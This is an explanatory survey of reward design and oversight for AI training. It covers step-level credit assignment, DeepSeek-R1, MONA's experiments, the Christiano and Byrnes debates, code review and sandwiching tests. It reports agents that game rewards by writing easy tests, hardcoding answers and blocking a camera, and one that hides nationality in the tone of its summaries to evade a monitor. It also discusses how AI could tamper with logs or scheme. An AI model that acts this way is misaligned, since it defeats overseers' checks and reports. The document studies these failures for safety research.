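Jia and colleagues also studied a popular way to label steps without people. A model finishes the problem many times from a given point in a solution, and the share of right answers estimates the chance of success from there. In the theatre example, that chance is 0.95⁵, or 77%, after five correct steps. A correct sixth step raises it to 81%, and a wrong one lowers it to zero. Jia and colleagues proved that this change, here +4 or −77 points, can serve as an optimal step reward. Rewarding the chance itself can lead to worse policies. For example, a model could keep restating a true line and earn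 another 81 points each time.

None of this shortens the wait for an outcome. The theorem is about the number of attempts, and each attempt needs a total score before the procedure can begin. For two designs of a public transport system, that score takes ten years to get. Finishing a solution many times doesn't help either, because each continuation needs its own result. A planner can judge a step in the design today but may be wrong, whereas the theorem compares outcomes with true step scores.

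### Why laboratories turned to checkable answers

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how far a model could get when trained on final answers alone. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a model called R1-Zero on mathematics, programming and logic problems, with no human solutions to imitate and no reward model. A program rewarded the model when its final answer matched the correct one or its code passed a set of tests. The model received a second reward, weighted equally, for putting its answer in the required format.

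For each problem, the model wrote 16 solutions. The training program scored solution i by comparing its reward, rᵢ, with the others in the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four of the 16 are right, each right solution scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Every token in a solution gets the same score, so this method doesn't locate the mistake in step 6 and instead relies on scoring many solutions. DeepSeek trained on 512 solutions at a time for 10,400 rounds, more than five million in all. People spending five minutes on each would have needed about 250 person-years.

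R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, a competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It also solved 95.9% of the MATH sample on which OpenAI's process reward model had reached 78%. DeepSeek started from a much stronger model, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the two methods, but it does show that step labels were unnecessary for problems of that difficulty.

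DeepSeek had tried process reward models early in the project and gave three reasons for dropping them:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Labels from models may not be good enough, and labels from people don't scale.
- A model trained on a learned reward finds ways to exploit it, and retraining the reward model to prevent this takes more computation and complicates the whole process.

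In DeepSeek's experiments, process reward models helped to rank finished solutions and guide a search for better ones, but these benefits were small compared with the added computation. DeepSeek reported this as its own experience and did not conclude that the approach could never work. Fear of reward hacking also led it to avoid outcome reward models on reasoning problems, so its objection was to learned reward models in general, not just those that score steps.

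DeepSeek also chose not to supervise the steps because its researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would keep a model from discovering better ones. R1-Zero learned to recheck its work and try alternatives without being shown how, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. When the researchers later added a reward for keeping to one language, the text became more readable and performance fell slightly. That drop is a small alignment tax for making the reasoning easier for a supervisor to follow, the opposite of what OpenAI had found in 2023.

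The results were weaker where checking took longer. The finished model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 79.8% on AIME, about double the 39.2% scored by DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same base. On repairs to real software, DeepSeek-R1 scored only 49.2%, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the smaller gain to evaluation that was slow, though only in comparison with checking a number, and that kept the researchers from using much reinforcement learning on software tasks. For tasks such as writing, which have no reliable automatic check, the company used human-written data and only a few hundred rounds of reinforcement learning, because longer training on a learned reward led to reward hacking.

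### Credit for the steps of an agent

Agents have made credit assignment pressing again. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, describes agents that act for ten to more than 100 turns before getting a result. If the agent issues one wrong command at turn 3, dozens of correct commands after it receive the same penalty as the mistake. A useful action may also help only much later. The survey *The Horizon Gap* gives the example of notes that an agent saves to memory, whose value depends on whichever later step uses them.

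An agent's step is usually harder to judge than a line of arithmetic. Opening a web page is neither correct nor incorrect in itself, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that researchers therefore have to estimate its value from the final outcome. Of the 42 methods that Zhang examined in full, 32 were designed at least partly to handle steps that nobody could check directly.

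Even a complete record of outcomes may not show what a step contributed. Suppose an agent restarts a server on half of all days, depending on something the log doesn't record, and every day goes well. The restarts may have prevented failures, or they may have been unnecessary and would have caused failures on the other days. The log would look the same in both cases. Zhang proves that in such situations text records cannot show even whether a step helped or hurt. A researcher can find out by restoring the server to the same state and trying both actions, but nobody can do this for a city's decision to buy buses.

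Paying people to label every step is the most direct remedy, but it has not become common. *TRCA* (2026) notes that it requires large-scale annotation, while automatic labels often require many repeated runs. Recent methods are meant to extract more information from the runs that training already produces.

*SCAD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides an agent's work into planning and execution, with a single model in both roles. As planner, the model assigns one subtask at a time, such as finding out who founded a company, and reads a short report before choosing the next. As executor, it sees only the original task and its own subtask, and uses search tools to write the report.

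The training program assigns credit for planning by comparing runs. It runs the agent several times on the same question and groups the runs in which the agent has so far requested similar subtasks and received similar reports. Suppose eight runs share the same beginning. In four of them the agent then looks up the founder, and three succeed. In the other four it looks up the head office, and only one succeeds. The program credits the decision to look up the founder and penalizes the decision to look up the head office, in addition to giving each run its ordinary score for success or failure.

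Credit for execution comes mainly from a second model, the teacher, which scores each token by how much more or less probable it is under the teacher than under the student. The executor also shares the reward if the whole run succeeds, but it isn't penalised if the run fails, because it may have correctly carried out a badly chosen subtask. In the theatre example, the correct multiplication in step 8 would not be penalised for the run's failure.

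The researchers tested a model with 4 billion parameters on 11 collections of questions that require looking things up.

| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 17.6% |
| Final outcomes only, the same for every token | 36.3% |
| Separate credit for planning and execution, no teacher (HiPER) | 41.5% |
| Outcomes and a teacher, weighted by turn (ATOD) | 41.6% |
| SCAD | 46.1% |

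SCAD beat the strongest competing method by 4.48 percentage points here and by 4.19 on tasks that also involved images. HiPER's score suggests that assigning credit more finely adds about five points even without a teacher. SCAD slightly outperformed its teacher, which averaged 45.6%, so the student did more than copy it.

No person labelled any of these steps. An automatic check compared the final result with a reference answer, and the teacher supplied the rest. The training program used the reports passed between executor and planner only to match similar runs, and nothing verified them. A false report in a successful run could therefore earn a reward, much like the "two days in a day" error.

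Comparisons between a few runs are also noisy. If three of four runs succeed after one choice and one of four after another, the difference may come from what happened later. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by weighting each step's credit according to how much of the variation in results the step itself seems to explain. When later events explain most of the variation, training falls back on the score for the whole run. The method consistently improved results on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. It needed no additional runs or models, and again no human labels.

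For slow tasks, the important difference between these methods is how soon they can score a step. SCAD's planning credit and AdaStep's weights are calculated from finished runs, and hindsight methods revise the value of earlier steps once the result is known. For the transport system, these scores too would take ten years to become available. SCAD's teacher can score a step immediately, as can the judge in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026), a general-purpose model that rates each step without any special training. The paper cites evidence that such models judge steps better than trained process reward models on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

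Using a quick judge raises DeepSeek's third objection again. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on learned step scores can exploit flaws in the scoring without reasoning any better, and an agent might also pursue a well-scored subgoal for its own sake. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* uses a program instead of a learned judge to check that each step returns the right kind of result. Such a check is hard to fool but can show only that a step is well formed. It could confirm that the transport planner's forecast is a number of passengers, but not that the number is plausible.

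## Approving each action before its results are known

An overseer can judge whether a transport planner's forecast is plausible before any results exist. Training on such judgements in effect splits the task in time. The model proposes one action, the overseer scores it by how good its consequences are likely to be, and the model learns from that score immediately rather than from the results ten years later.

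Paul Christiano, who helped to propose iterated amplification, argued in an essay on reward design that there is little alternative to this approach for very long tasks. Suppose developers want an AI to increase human happiness. The AI might then need to support basic science that will improve cancer treatment decades from now. In theory it could learn to do this from measured happiness alone, but nobody can run trials that take forty years each. Christiano concluded that the reward has to include the overseer's expectations about the long run, so the overseer must both predict what will happen and judge how good it would be. This limits the AI to what the overseer can recognise as good, a limit Christiano accepted for lack of other options. The overseer may still watch an action's short-term effects before scoring it.

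Such scores will be noisy. To find out what a cup of coffee does for Alice's life, an overseer could estimate her happiness a year from now with and without the coffee, then subtract. Both estimates would be so uncertain that their errors would be much larger than the difference. Christiano therefore suggested that overseers compare two actions directly, which lets them ignore whatever the actions have in common.

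### When credit for progress adds up

An overseer who scores actions by where they lead gives credit for means as well as ends. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds these credits up over the whole task, and the total can favour an AI that never reaches the end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, demonstrate this with a model of just three situations. They also imagine an AI therapist that treats people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, which makes the model easier to follow. Each day, the therapist is in one of these situations:

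- **Waiting.** The reward is 0, and there is a 1% chance that a patient arrives for the next day.
- **Short exercise.** The patient resists a compulsion for one minute. This is unpleasant, so the reward is −1.
- **Cure.** The reward is 100. The patient then leaves, and the therapist goes back to waiting.

After a short exercise, the therapist can either repeat it the next day or move on to the cure. The wait, the exercise and the cure together take 102 days on average and earn 99 points, or 0.97 points a day. Suppose the developers want to encourage progress, so they use a proxy reward that gives 5 points for the exercise instead of −1.

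| What the AI does | True reward per day | Proxy reward per day |
|---|---|---|
| Cures each patient, then waits for another | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Repeats the short exercise for ever | −1 | 5 |

The AI earns the most reward under the proxy by never curing anyone. Even a credit of 1 point, a hundredth of the reward for a cure, would cause this.

The general result uses the value of a situation, which is the reward the AI can expect from there onwards, relative to its long-run average. Marklund and colleagues consider proxies of the form

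proxy = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

where β measures how far the proxy treats means as ends. They prove that for any β above zero, however small, the policy that maximises the proxy stays at the means for ever and gets the worst possible true reward, provided that the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to return to. If β is 0.1, a goal worth more than 900 and a daily chance of a new patient below one in 30 are sufficient.

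People can create such proxies without meaning to. When labellers compare two short clips of behaviour, they may prefer the one that ends in a more promising position. Reward models are usually trained as if labellers compared only what happened during the clips. Marklund and colleagues prove that if labellers compare single steps by how promising the resulting positions are, a reward model with enough data learns the value itself, so β is 1.

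The proof covers only the three-situation model, but researchers have seen similar behaviour in practice. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In a 1998 experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving towards a goal, and the cyclist learned to ride in circles around the goal. The risk is greatest when an AI can rarely return to the goal but can return to the means without limit.

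Rewarding progress, known as reward shaping, is still useful because it speeds up learning. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell gave a condition under which it leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer assigns each situation s a number called its potential, Φ(s), and rewards only changes in potential:

added reward for moving from s to s′ = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now. Over a whole run, the potentials of the intermediate situations cancel out, leaving

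γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

where s₀ is the first situation and s_T the one after T steps. If γ is below 1 and the run never ends, the first term shrinks to zero. If the run does end, the designer can set the final potential to zero. Either way, the total depends only on where the AI started, so no choice of actions can increase it. No other form of added reward guarantees this in every environment.

In the therapist example, if γ is 1 and the potential is 0 while waiting and 6 during an exercise or a cure, the AI gains 6 points when an exercise begins, gains nothing for repeating it, and loses 6 when the cured patient leaves. Curing patients still averages 0.97 points a day, and endless exercises still average −1.

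This kind of shaping does not change which policy is best under the original reward, so if that reward has a flaw, the AI will still learn to exploit it, perhaps sooner.

### Training on one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposed training an AI on each step without counting rewards from later steps. The overseer still looks further ahead when deciding whether to approve a step, so the method is called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that takes at least two steps.

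The two objectives for choosing an action aᵢ are:

```
Ordinary reinforcement learning:
    maximise  r_i + γ r_(i+1) + γ² r_(i+2) + ... + γ^(T−i) r_T

MONA:
    maximise  r_i + A_i
```

In both, rᵢ is the immediate reward for step i, and T is the last step. The overseer's approval, Aᵢ, is an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

The agent carries out the whole task as usual. The training program then splits the record into single steps, adds each step's approval to its reward, and updates the model on each step as if it were a complete task. Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Correct tests earn 0.1, whether they are easy or thorough. The program then earns 1.0 by passing all the easy tests, or 0.6 by passing some of the thorough ones. With γ equal to 1, ordinary training credits easy tests with 1.1 and thorough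 tests with 0.7, so the agent learns to write easy ones. MONA credits both with 0.1. The later reward still trains the agent to write programs, but no longer affects how it writes tests.

Labelling each step does not by itself stop an agent from learning to set up later rewards. If training adds the labels up, it favours steps that look good and also lead to a high reward later. In the discussion of their post about *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah therefore describe the work as mainly about preventing later rewards from reinforcing earlier steps. The agent then gains nothing by influencing later rewards, but it can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

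In the therapist example, if the value of waiting is set at 0, the exercise is worth about 97 and the cure about 99. Using these values as rewards in ordinary training would give the AI 97 points a day for repeating the exercise and only about 2 for curing patients. If an overseer instead uses them as approval and the AI is trained to look only one step ahead, it chooses a cure at 99 over another exercise at 97. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that MONA finds the best policy if approval equals the future reward that the best policy would earn. Real overseers only have estimates, and a small error could reverse a two-point gap. Comparing the two options directly, as Christiano suggested, should help.

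### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. Both methods used the same rewards and approval, so the only difference was whether later rewards could reinforce earlier actions.

In the first task, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The researchers judged the finished programs with separate, high-quality tests. One problem was to decide whether a triangle has two equal sides. If all ten tests used such triangles, a program that always answered "true" would pass them.

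Over ten runs of each method, models given ordinary training learned to write easy tests with trivial solutions. They earned more of the measured reward than models trained with MONA, but their programs did worse on the separate tests. A developer would normally see only the measured reward, so MONA would look worse. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, which may have affected what it tried during training.

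MONA did not prevent reward hacking within a single step. Sometimes the agent wrote a program that listed the expected answer to each test. The researchers discouraged this by penalising long programs.

The second task was to decide on invented loan applications without considering nationality. The model summarised each application, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model then had to accept or reject the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best average score without using nationality was

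0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

Across five runs, MONA came close to this score. The agent from ordinary training scored nearly 1, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, it reported a very low debt-to-income ratio. For an otherwise identical English teacher, it stressed how little income was left. When the researchers changed the nationality on the applications, its score fell sharply, while MONA's barely changed.

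MONA lost about 30 percentage points of accuracy here, all of which had come from information the designers did not want the agent to use. The researchers later noticed that in one run they had accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the result was almost the same. They suspect that the model's earlier safety training had already made it reluctant to mention nationality. The monitor may therefore have contributed less to the hidden code than the original experiment suggested.

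The third task tested longer plans in a simple simulation. An agent on a four-by-four grid had up to 50 moves to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earned 1 point for each box it pushed in and lost 0.01 for each move. The task ended when a camera detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera's view with one box and then push in both.

| Training method | Blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes | Pushed in one box as intended |
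|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports these figures, which come from the researchers' released data for a small neural network. One of the three ordinary training runs did not learn the hack, so the figures somewhat overstate how reliably ordinary training produces it. When MONA training started from an agent that always blocked the camera, the agent unlearned the trick, so MONA can remove hacks as well as keep an agent from discovering them.

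Farquhar and colleagues also varied how many steps the agent was trained to look ahead in the simulation. Longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera. When they added errors to the approval, an agent that looked one step ahead did the task less consistently, but looking a few steps further restored good performance without hacking. Even the approval with errors was based on a policy that already did the task perfectly, which an overseer of a difficult real task would not have.

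### What approval may depend on

Approval has to depend on how good an action seems beforehand, not on what happened afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues showed why by repeating the loan experiment with a different source of approval. A fixed copy of the model read each summary and made a decision, and the result became the summary's score. The agent again learned to encode nationality, because the fixed copy responded to the tone of the summaries. The same problem rules out labelling a step in a mathematical solution by finishing the solution from that step many times and counting the right answers.

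The most cautious overseer would approve a step only if it helped with a plan that the overseer could finish alone. This is safe but very restrictive. Farquhar and colleagues prefer an overseer who predicts how useful the step will be if the AI carries on, since people can often recognise a good plan that they could not have made. They based approval on such predictions in their main experiments.

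Overseers could also consult better forecasters, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. But this brings back some of the risk. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden code and correctly predict a high score without mentioning that the agent was cheating. Simulating the outcome is riskier still, and carrying out the whole plan to see how much reward it gets is ordinary reinforcement learning.

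A reasonable exception is to let the overseer see the immediate result of a small action. For an agent that uses a computer, Farquhar and colleagues would show the overseer the page that appears after a click, which should prevent many simple mistakes.

Nobody has yet shown that approval learned from examples works well. Heath replaced the perfect approval in the camera task with two trained classifiers. One predicted whether an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other predicted whether it belonged to the hack. The approval was the difference between their estimates. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may have learned too little to do the task or block the camera. The result doesn't show whether learned approval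 is safe once an agent becomes competent.

### Plans that the overseer cannot appreciate

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes had described and criticised this approach before the MONA paper appeared, and Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that it was the same idea. Byrnes agreed that it solves one problem. Without it, an AI might improperly gain a little money or influence, do its task better as a result, and be rewarded before anyone noticed. Repeated training could then make the AI bolder and more skilful at this. One-step approval prevents this because each action is scored before any benefit from it arrives.

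However, Byrnes thought that the loss of ability might be so large that the AI could not do anything important. For example, an AI designing an aeroplane might propose asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. Only someone who knows the design in detail could tell whether this is an excellent question. Because training favours whatever earns the most approval, the overseer must also be able to rate this question above thousands of others that sound just as good but would not advance the project. In the worst case, checking a step would mean redoing much of the work that led to it.

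Steps that gather information are especially hard to judge. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that says it is unsure about laser safety rules and asks to buy the official standard for $225. The overseer cannot see whether the AI is really unsure. A request that sounds reasonable gets the same approval either way, so training doesn't teach the AI to ask about what it needs to know.

Some good actions may have reasons that no overseer can follow. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, played a move (move 37) that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer who scored moves in advance would probably have rejected it.

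Farquhar and colleagues accept this last point and say that such a move would be "difficult, if not impossible" to learn with MONA. They consider the loss worthwhile for AI much more capable than people, because an overseer who can't understand a plan can't tell whether it is brilliant or harmful. A company's business plan, unlike a game of Go, has no reliable score that would show which it is.

The MONA paper also argues that the method doesn't limit an AI to what its overseer could do. The AI can work faster, try more options and explain ideas the overseer would never have had. If approval reflects how well an expert would do from each point onwards, MONA's policy is provably at least as good as the expert's. In the loan task, the agent improved during training even though its monitor was a copy of the model it started from. But the agent also received a reward for correct decisions, so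 it was not learning from approval alone.

The overseer doesn't have to be right every time. In the discussion of their post, Farquhar and colleagues considered an agent booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on the menu, but would then see the menu page and approve going back. The agent would waste some time but still book the table. For more difficult steps, the overseer could spend thousands of hours of research on a single score, because training can use scores collected in advance.

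These replies work best when the overseer can see what went wrong or study the step on its own. They are less convincing in the case of the bolt supplier, where the difficulty is months of accumulated context. The language-model experiments had only two steps, so they provide no evidence about projects that last months.

Byrnes also worried that an AI trained to think hard about each step might develop long-term goals anyway. It could then take a step that looks good to the overseer and also serves those goals. Farquhar and colleagues agree that this could happen. MONA removes the reward for long-term scheming, but it can't guarantee that an AI won't scheme for other reasons.

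### Whether developers will train on long-run results anyway

If judging steps in advance makes an AI less useful, developers may prefer to wait for results. Christiano expected them to be tempted to do this even on short tasks. A company could evaluate an AI's code by reading it and asking for explanations, or it could run the code and see what users say in the first hour. Running the code is an extremely useful check, and it becomes more useful as the AI's decisions get harder to judge in advance.

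But this also rewards code that hides its faults, for example by altering logs or faking user reports. Suppose the company discovers the tampering a month later and adds it to the training data as an example of what not to do. The AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that people would discover within a month, in which case the company has trained it to plan further ahead. Christiano guessed, with little confidence, that there was a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the same methods.

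A critic replied that companies would have good reasons to prevent this, because much of the damage from a dishonest AI, unlike the damage from carbon emissions, falls on the company that uses it. Companies already take expensive precautions against dishonest employees. Christiano agreed that the visible cases would cost money, but thought companies could remove them with a little more training. That would protect their profits without showing whether the AI had become honest or just more careful.

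In another exchange, Christiano and an opponent disagreed about whether there would be enough long-run results to train on. The opponent argued that results which take a year arrive too slowly to shape an AI much. Developers could instead use them as an independent check on AI trained with faster feedback, since the AI would not have learned to game a measure it had never trained on. Christiano thought that collecting 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans was realistic. Training on tasks that take from one second to one month already spans a factor of more than two million in duration, and extending it to two years adds only a factor of 24. Christiano put the chance that long-run results would be too expensive for training at close to 50%.

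When a reader asked why AI companies had not already adopted MONA if it worked, Farquhar and colleagues declined to speculate about the companies' reasons, but noted that MONA often lowers the measured reward and that they saw little serious reward hacking in early 2025. They recommended better monitoring for the AI systems of that time and saw MONA as preparation for more capable ones.

Other critics thought that developers would adopt short-sighted training on their own once long-term reward hacking caused them obvious trouble. MONA would help most when developers can't see the hacking, but they would then see only that MONA's scores were lower. In the programming experiment, researchers could tell that the lower-scoring agent was better only because they had a separate set of good tests, and nobody has such tests for a ten-year transport plan.

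## Software: helping people check code and state requirements

Most software is harder to check than a programming puzzle with a good set of tests, but easier than a ten-year transport plan with none. Tests catch many faults in seconds, but someone still has to decide whether the program is right and whether it does what the customer wanted. Engineers usually do this by reading each proposed change, known as a pull request, before it goes into the program. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which studies the challenges AI-assisted programming creates for reviewers, notes that earlier research has linked this kind of programming to changes in the number of pull requests, how long reviews take and how deep they go.

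In the survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 62.5% of reviewers said they check AI-written changes more deeply, because such code can look clean and still be wrong. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers have 11.8% more rounds of discussion about AI-written code than about human-written code. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers tens of thousands of pull requests per quarter in open-source AI projects, found that human review tends to fall as signs of automation increase. These findings could all be true if reviewers study some changes closely and let more of the others through unread.

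Some reviewers have started splitting the work themselves. One said in the survey, "I no longer review broad generated refactors in one pass" (a refactor reorganises code without changing what it does). A 2024 experiment measured how much splitting a finished program helps the person checking it. A 2026 experiment instead split the customer's request, before anyone wrote code.

### Splitting a program for the person who repairs it

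*Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* took incorrect programs that GPT-4 had written for competition problems and divided each one into functions, which are named pieces of code that each do one job. This changed only how the code was arranged. The original mistakes remained, and an automatic check confirmed that the programs gave the same outputs on the tests as before.

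The same program can be split in many ways, and the researchers wanted the one that would help a person most. They measured this with what they call assistive value, or AssistV:

AssistV = ∫₀ᵀ s(t) dt

Here s(t) is the share of test cases that the program passes after a person has spent time t repairing it, and T is the total time. Suppose a program passes 40% of its tests at first, and a person has 30 minutes to repair it. With one split, the person takes 20 minutes to find and fix the mistake, so the score is 0.4 × 20 + 1 × 10 = 18. With another split, the repair takes 10 minutes, so the score is 0.4 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 24. Splits that lead to quicker repairs score higher, and partial repairs also earn some credit.

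To collect examples, the researchers had several models split the same programs in different ways, then had people repair them and explain how each split had helped or hindered. From these records they picked just five pairs, each with a better and a worse split of one program. The five pairs went into the prompts for three stages, all of which used GPT-4:

1. **Critique.** The model reads an ordinary split and predicts what a person repairing the program would find unhelpful about it.
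2. **Refine.** The model rewrites the split to answer that criticism.
3. **Rank.** The model compares the candidates and picks the one it expects to have the highest AssistV.

One of the five pairs came from a puzzle about pirates emptying a row of numbered chests. On each turn, a pirate picks a number x for which chests x, 2x and 2x + 1 all exist, and takes a coin from each of the three that still has one. The program has to find the smallest number of turns that empties every chest, or report that this is impossible, as it is with one chest or an even number of chests.

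The worse split had separate functions for trivial jobs such as adding empty chests to the list, while the check for a single chest was inside the main calculation. The critique was that a split should follow the steps a person would think through, and that special cases should have their own functions. In the better split, one short function handled both impossible cases. A reader could confirm in seconds that it was right, then turn to the main calculation, where the mistake was. With three chests holding 1, 2 and 3 coins, each turn takes a coin from every chest that still has one, so the answer is 3, but the program's calculation gives 1.

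### The trial with programmers

Thirty programmers spent 177 hours repairing programs for 30 problems. Eleven were experts, including six medallists from national or international olympiads, and the other 19 could rarely solve hard problems on their own.

| Who repaired the programs | Fully repaired, original program | Fully repaired, split program |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% |
| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% |

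The paper's summary describes this as solving "33.3% more problems", but the gain is 33.3 percentage points, or ten more of the 30 problems for each group. Non-experts repaired more than twice as many programs as before, and slightly more than experts did without help. Splitting also cut the time non-experts took to reach programs that passed 68% of test cases on average from 40 minutes to 12, and experts worked 2.4 times as fast. Almost all the benefit came on hard problems, and splitting made little difference on problems that non-experts could repair within 25 minutes without it.

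For comparison, the researchers used a mechanical rule that turned every loop and every "if" statement into its own function. The rule produced the most functions and the simplest ones but did not help people much. A reviewer can find a leaf task easy to read and still learn very little from it about whether the program works.

The researchers also asked programmers to judge which of two splits of the same program would be more helpful, without repairing either. The majority view of three programmers matched the real AssistV results only 49.5% of the time, which is no better than chance.

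| How the better split was predicted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simpler code, by a standard measure | 48.4% |
| Programmers' guesses | 49.5% |
| GPT-3.5 without examples | 54.3% |
| GPT-3.5 with examples | 62.5% |
| GPT-4 without examples | 66.7% |
| GPT-4 with examples | 78.1% |

If people judge splits of code this badly, they may also be choosing poor splits outside programming without noticing. In iterated amplification, for example, a person decides how to split each question, and Ought's developers designed steps that seemed sensible to them. A model trained on people's stated preferences between splits would learn the same bad judgement. Measuring how people perform with each split avoids this, and five well-chosen pairs were enough to make a difference. The earlier finding that a small model could learn to produce better splits than GPT-4's ordinary ones is weaker evidence because, for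 human repairs, it relied on the ranking model's predictions instead of results from people.

The better splits also helped AI judges. GPT-4's accuracy in telling whether its own programs were correct rose from 10.2% to 42.9% on one set of problems and from 26.7% to 62.5% on another. Still, 42.9% on a yes-or-no question is far too low to rely on.

The trial was easier than real oversight because programmers could run their code and stop once it passed all the hidden tests, so they never had to decide for themselves whether a program was right. The researchers also did not test programs with subtle errors. Current models make far fewer obvious mistakes than GPT-4 did, so subtle errors are probably a larger share of what reviewers now have to find.

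### Sandwiching a model between non-experts and experts

A competition problem specifies exactly what the program must do, but a customer who asks for a recipe-sharing website leaves out nearly every requirement, such as how people log in and who may delete a recipe. If a model fills these gaps itself, its code can pass every test and still not be what the customer wanted.

To test whether ordinary customers can steer a model to professional work, researchers need someone who can recognise such work. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a kind of test called sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts use some method of oversight to try to get good work from the model without help from experts. When they are satisfied, experts judge the result. If it falls short, the researchers improve the method and try again. The eventual aim is a method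 reliable enough to work the first time, so that people can use it on tasks for which no experts exist. In one of Cotra's examples, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without consulting doctors or medical books.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* describes an early test of this kind, in which people answered questions with the help of an unreliable assistant and answer keys took the place of the experts. Some participants found it useful to split the task in a simple way, asking about each possible answer to an exam question as a separate true-or-false question in a fresh conversation. When the participants' combined vote indicated near certainty about an answer to an exam question, that answer was right only 81% of the time.

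### A request as a tree of small choices

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applied sandwiching to people who want a website but know little about software. The user starts with a sentence or two, and the model has to write a requirements document, which sets out what the website should do. Such a document is much quicker to judge than a finished website, and its faults show that the model misunderstood the request, whereas a fault in a website might just be a bug.

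Their method, Scalable Interactive Oversight, splits the request into a tree of decisions:

1. An AI agent turns the user's request into a tree with five main branches: an overview, the core functions, general requirements such as speed and security, business rules, and the design of the user experience.
2. At the next undecided leaf, the agent asks questions that the user can answer by choosing or ranking options. The user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know".
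3. The agent summarises the answers and adds them to a record of what the user wants.
4. It revises the rest of the tree to fit this record, then goes back to step 2.
5. When no decisions remain, a model writes the document from the record.

In one case, a hired user wanted a tool to monitor a website's speed and send alerts. The agent asked whether alerts should be quiet, balanced or sensitive, how to define "slow", and which regions mattered most. Answering each question is a leaf task, like checking a tender price, because it takes seconds and doesn't require a view of the whole project. The record carries earlier answers forward, so this method also loses less context than having people work on isolated pieces.

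The user accepted the agent's recommendation on the first two questions and chose global coverage on the third. Accepting a recommendation is quick, but it leaves the decision with the model. The finished document also had the same omission problem as the bus report. It left out two features of the intended product, a way for other programs to use the tool and a command-line version for technical staff.

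### The test on 37 websites

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 37 projects based on real websites. For each existing site, a language model wrote a requirements document to represent the user's hidden requirements. They scored each new document by the share of these requirements it met.

AI also took most of the human roles. DeepSeek-R1 played the non-expert user, with access to the hidden document, and another model did the expert's scoring. On a sample of questions where human annotators had agreed on an answer, DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer 68% of the time. The annotators had agreed with one another on 72% of the questions. Three AI judges agreed with each other on 87% to 90% of their scores.

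| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no questions | Ordinary conversation | Tree of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

The paper's headline figure is a 54% relative improvement for Gemini over ordinary conversation, a gain of 19.5 percentage points. Gemini did better without asking any questions than it did in conversation, and the relative gain over that result is 19%. Claude scored only about two points higher with the tree than with the coding tool.

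The gains also depend on how one averages the scores. If the five parts of the document count equally, Gemini's gain over conversation falls from 54% to 31%, and GPT-5's from 33% to 18%. The tree still scored higher than conversation with all three models, so the improvement looks real, but its size is uncertain.

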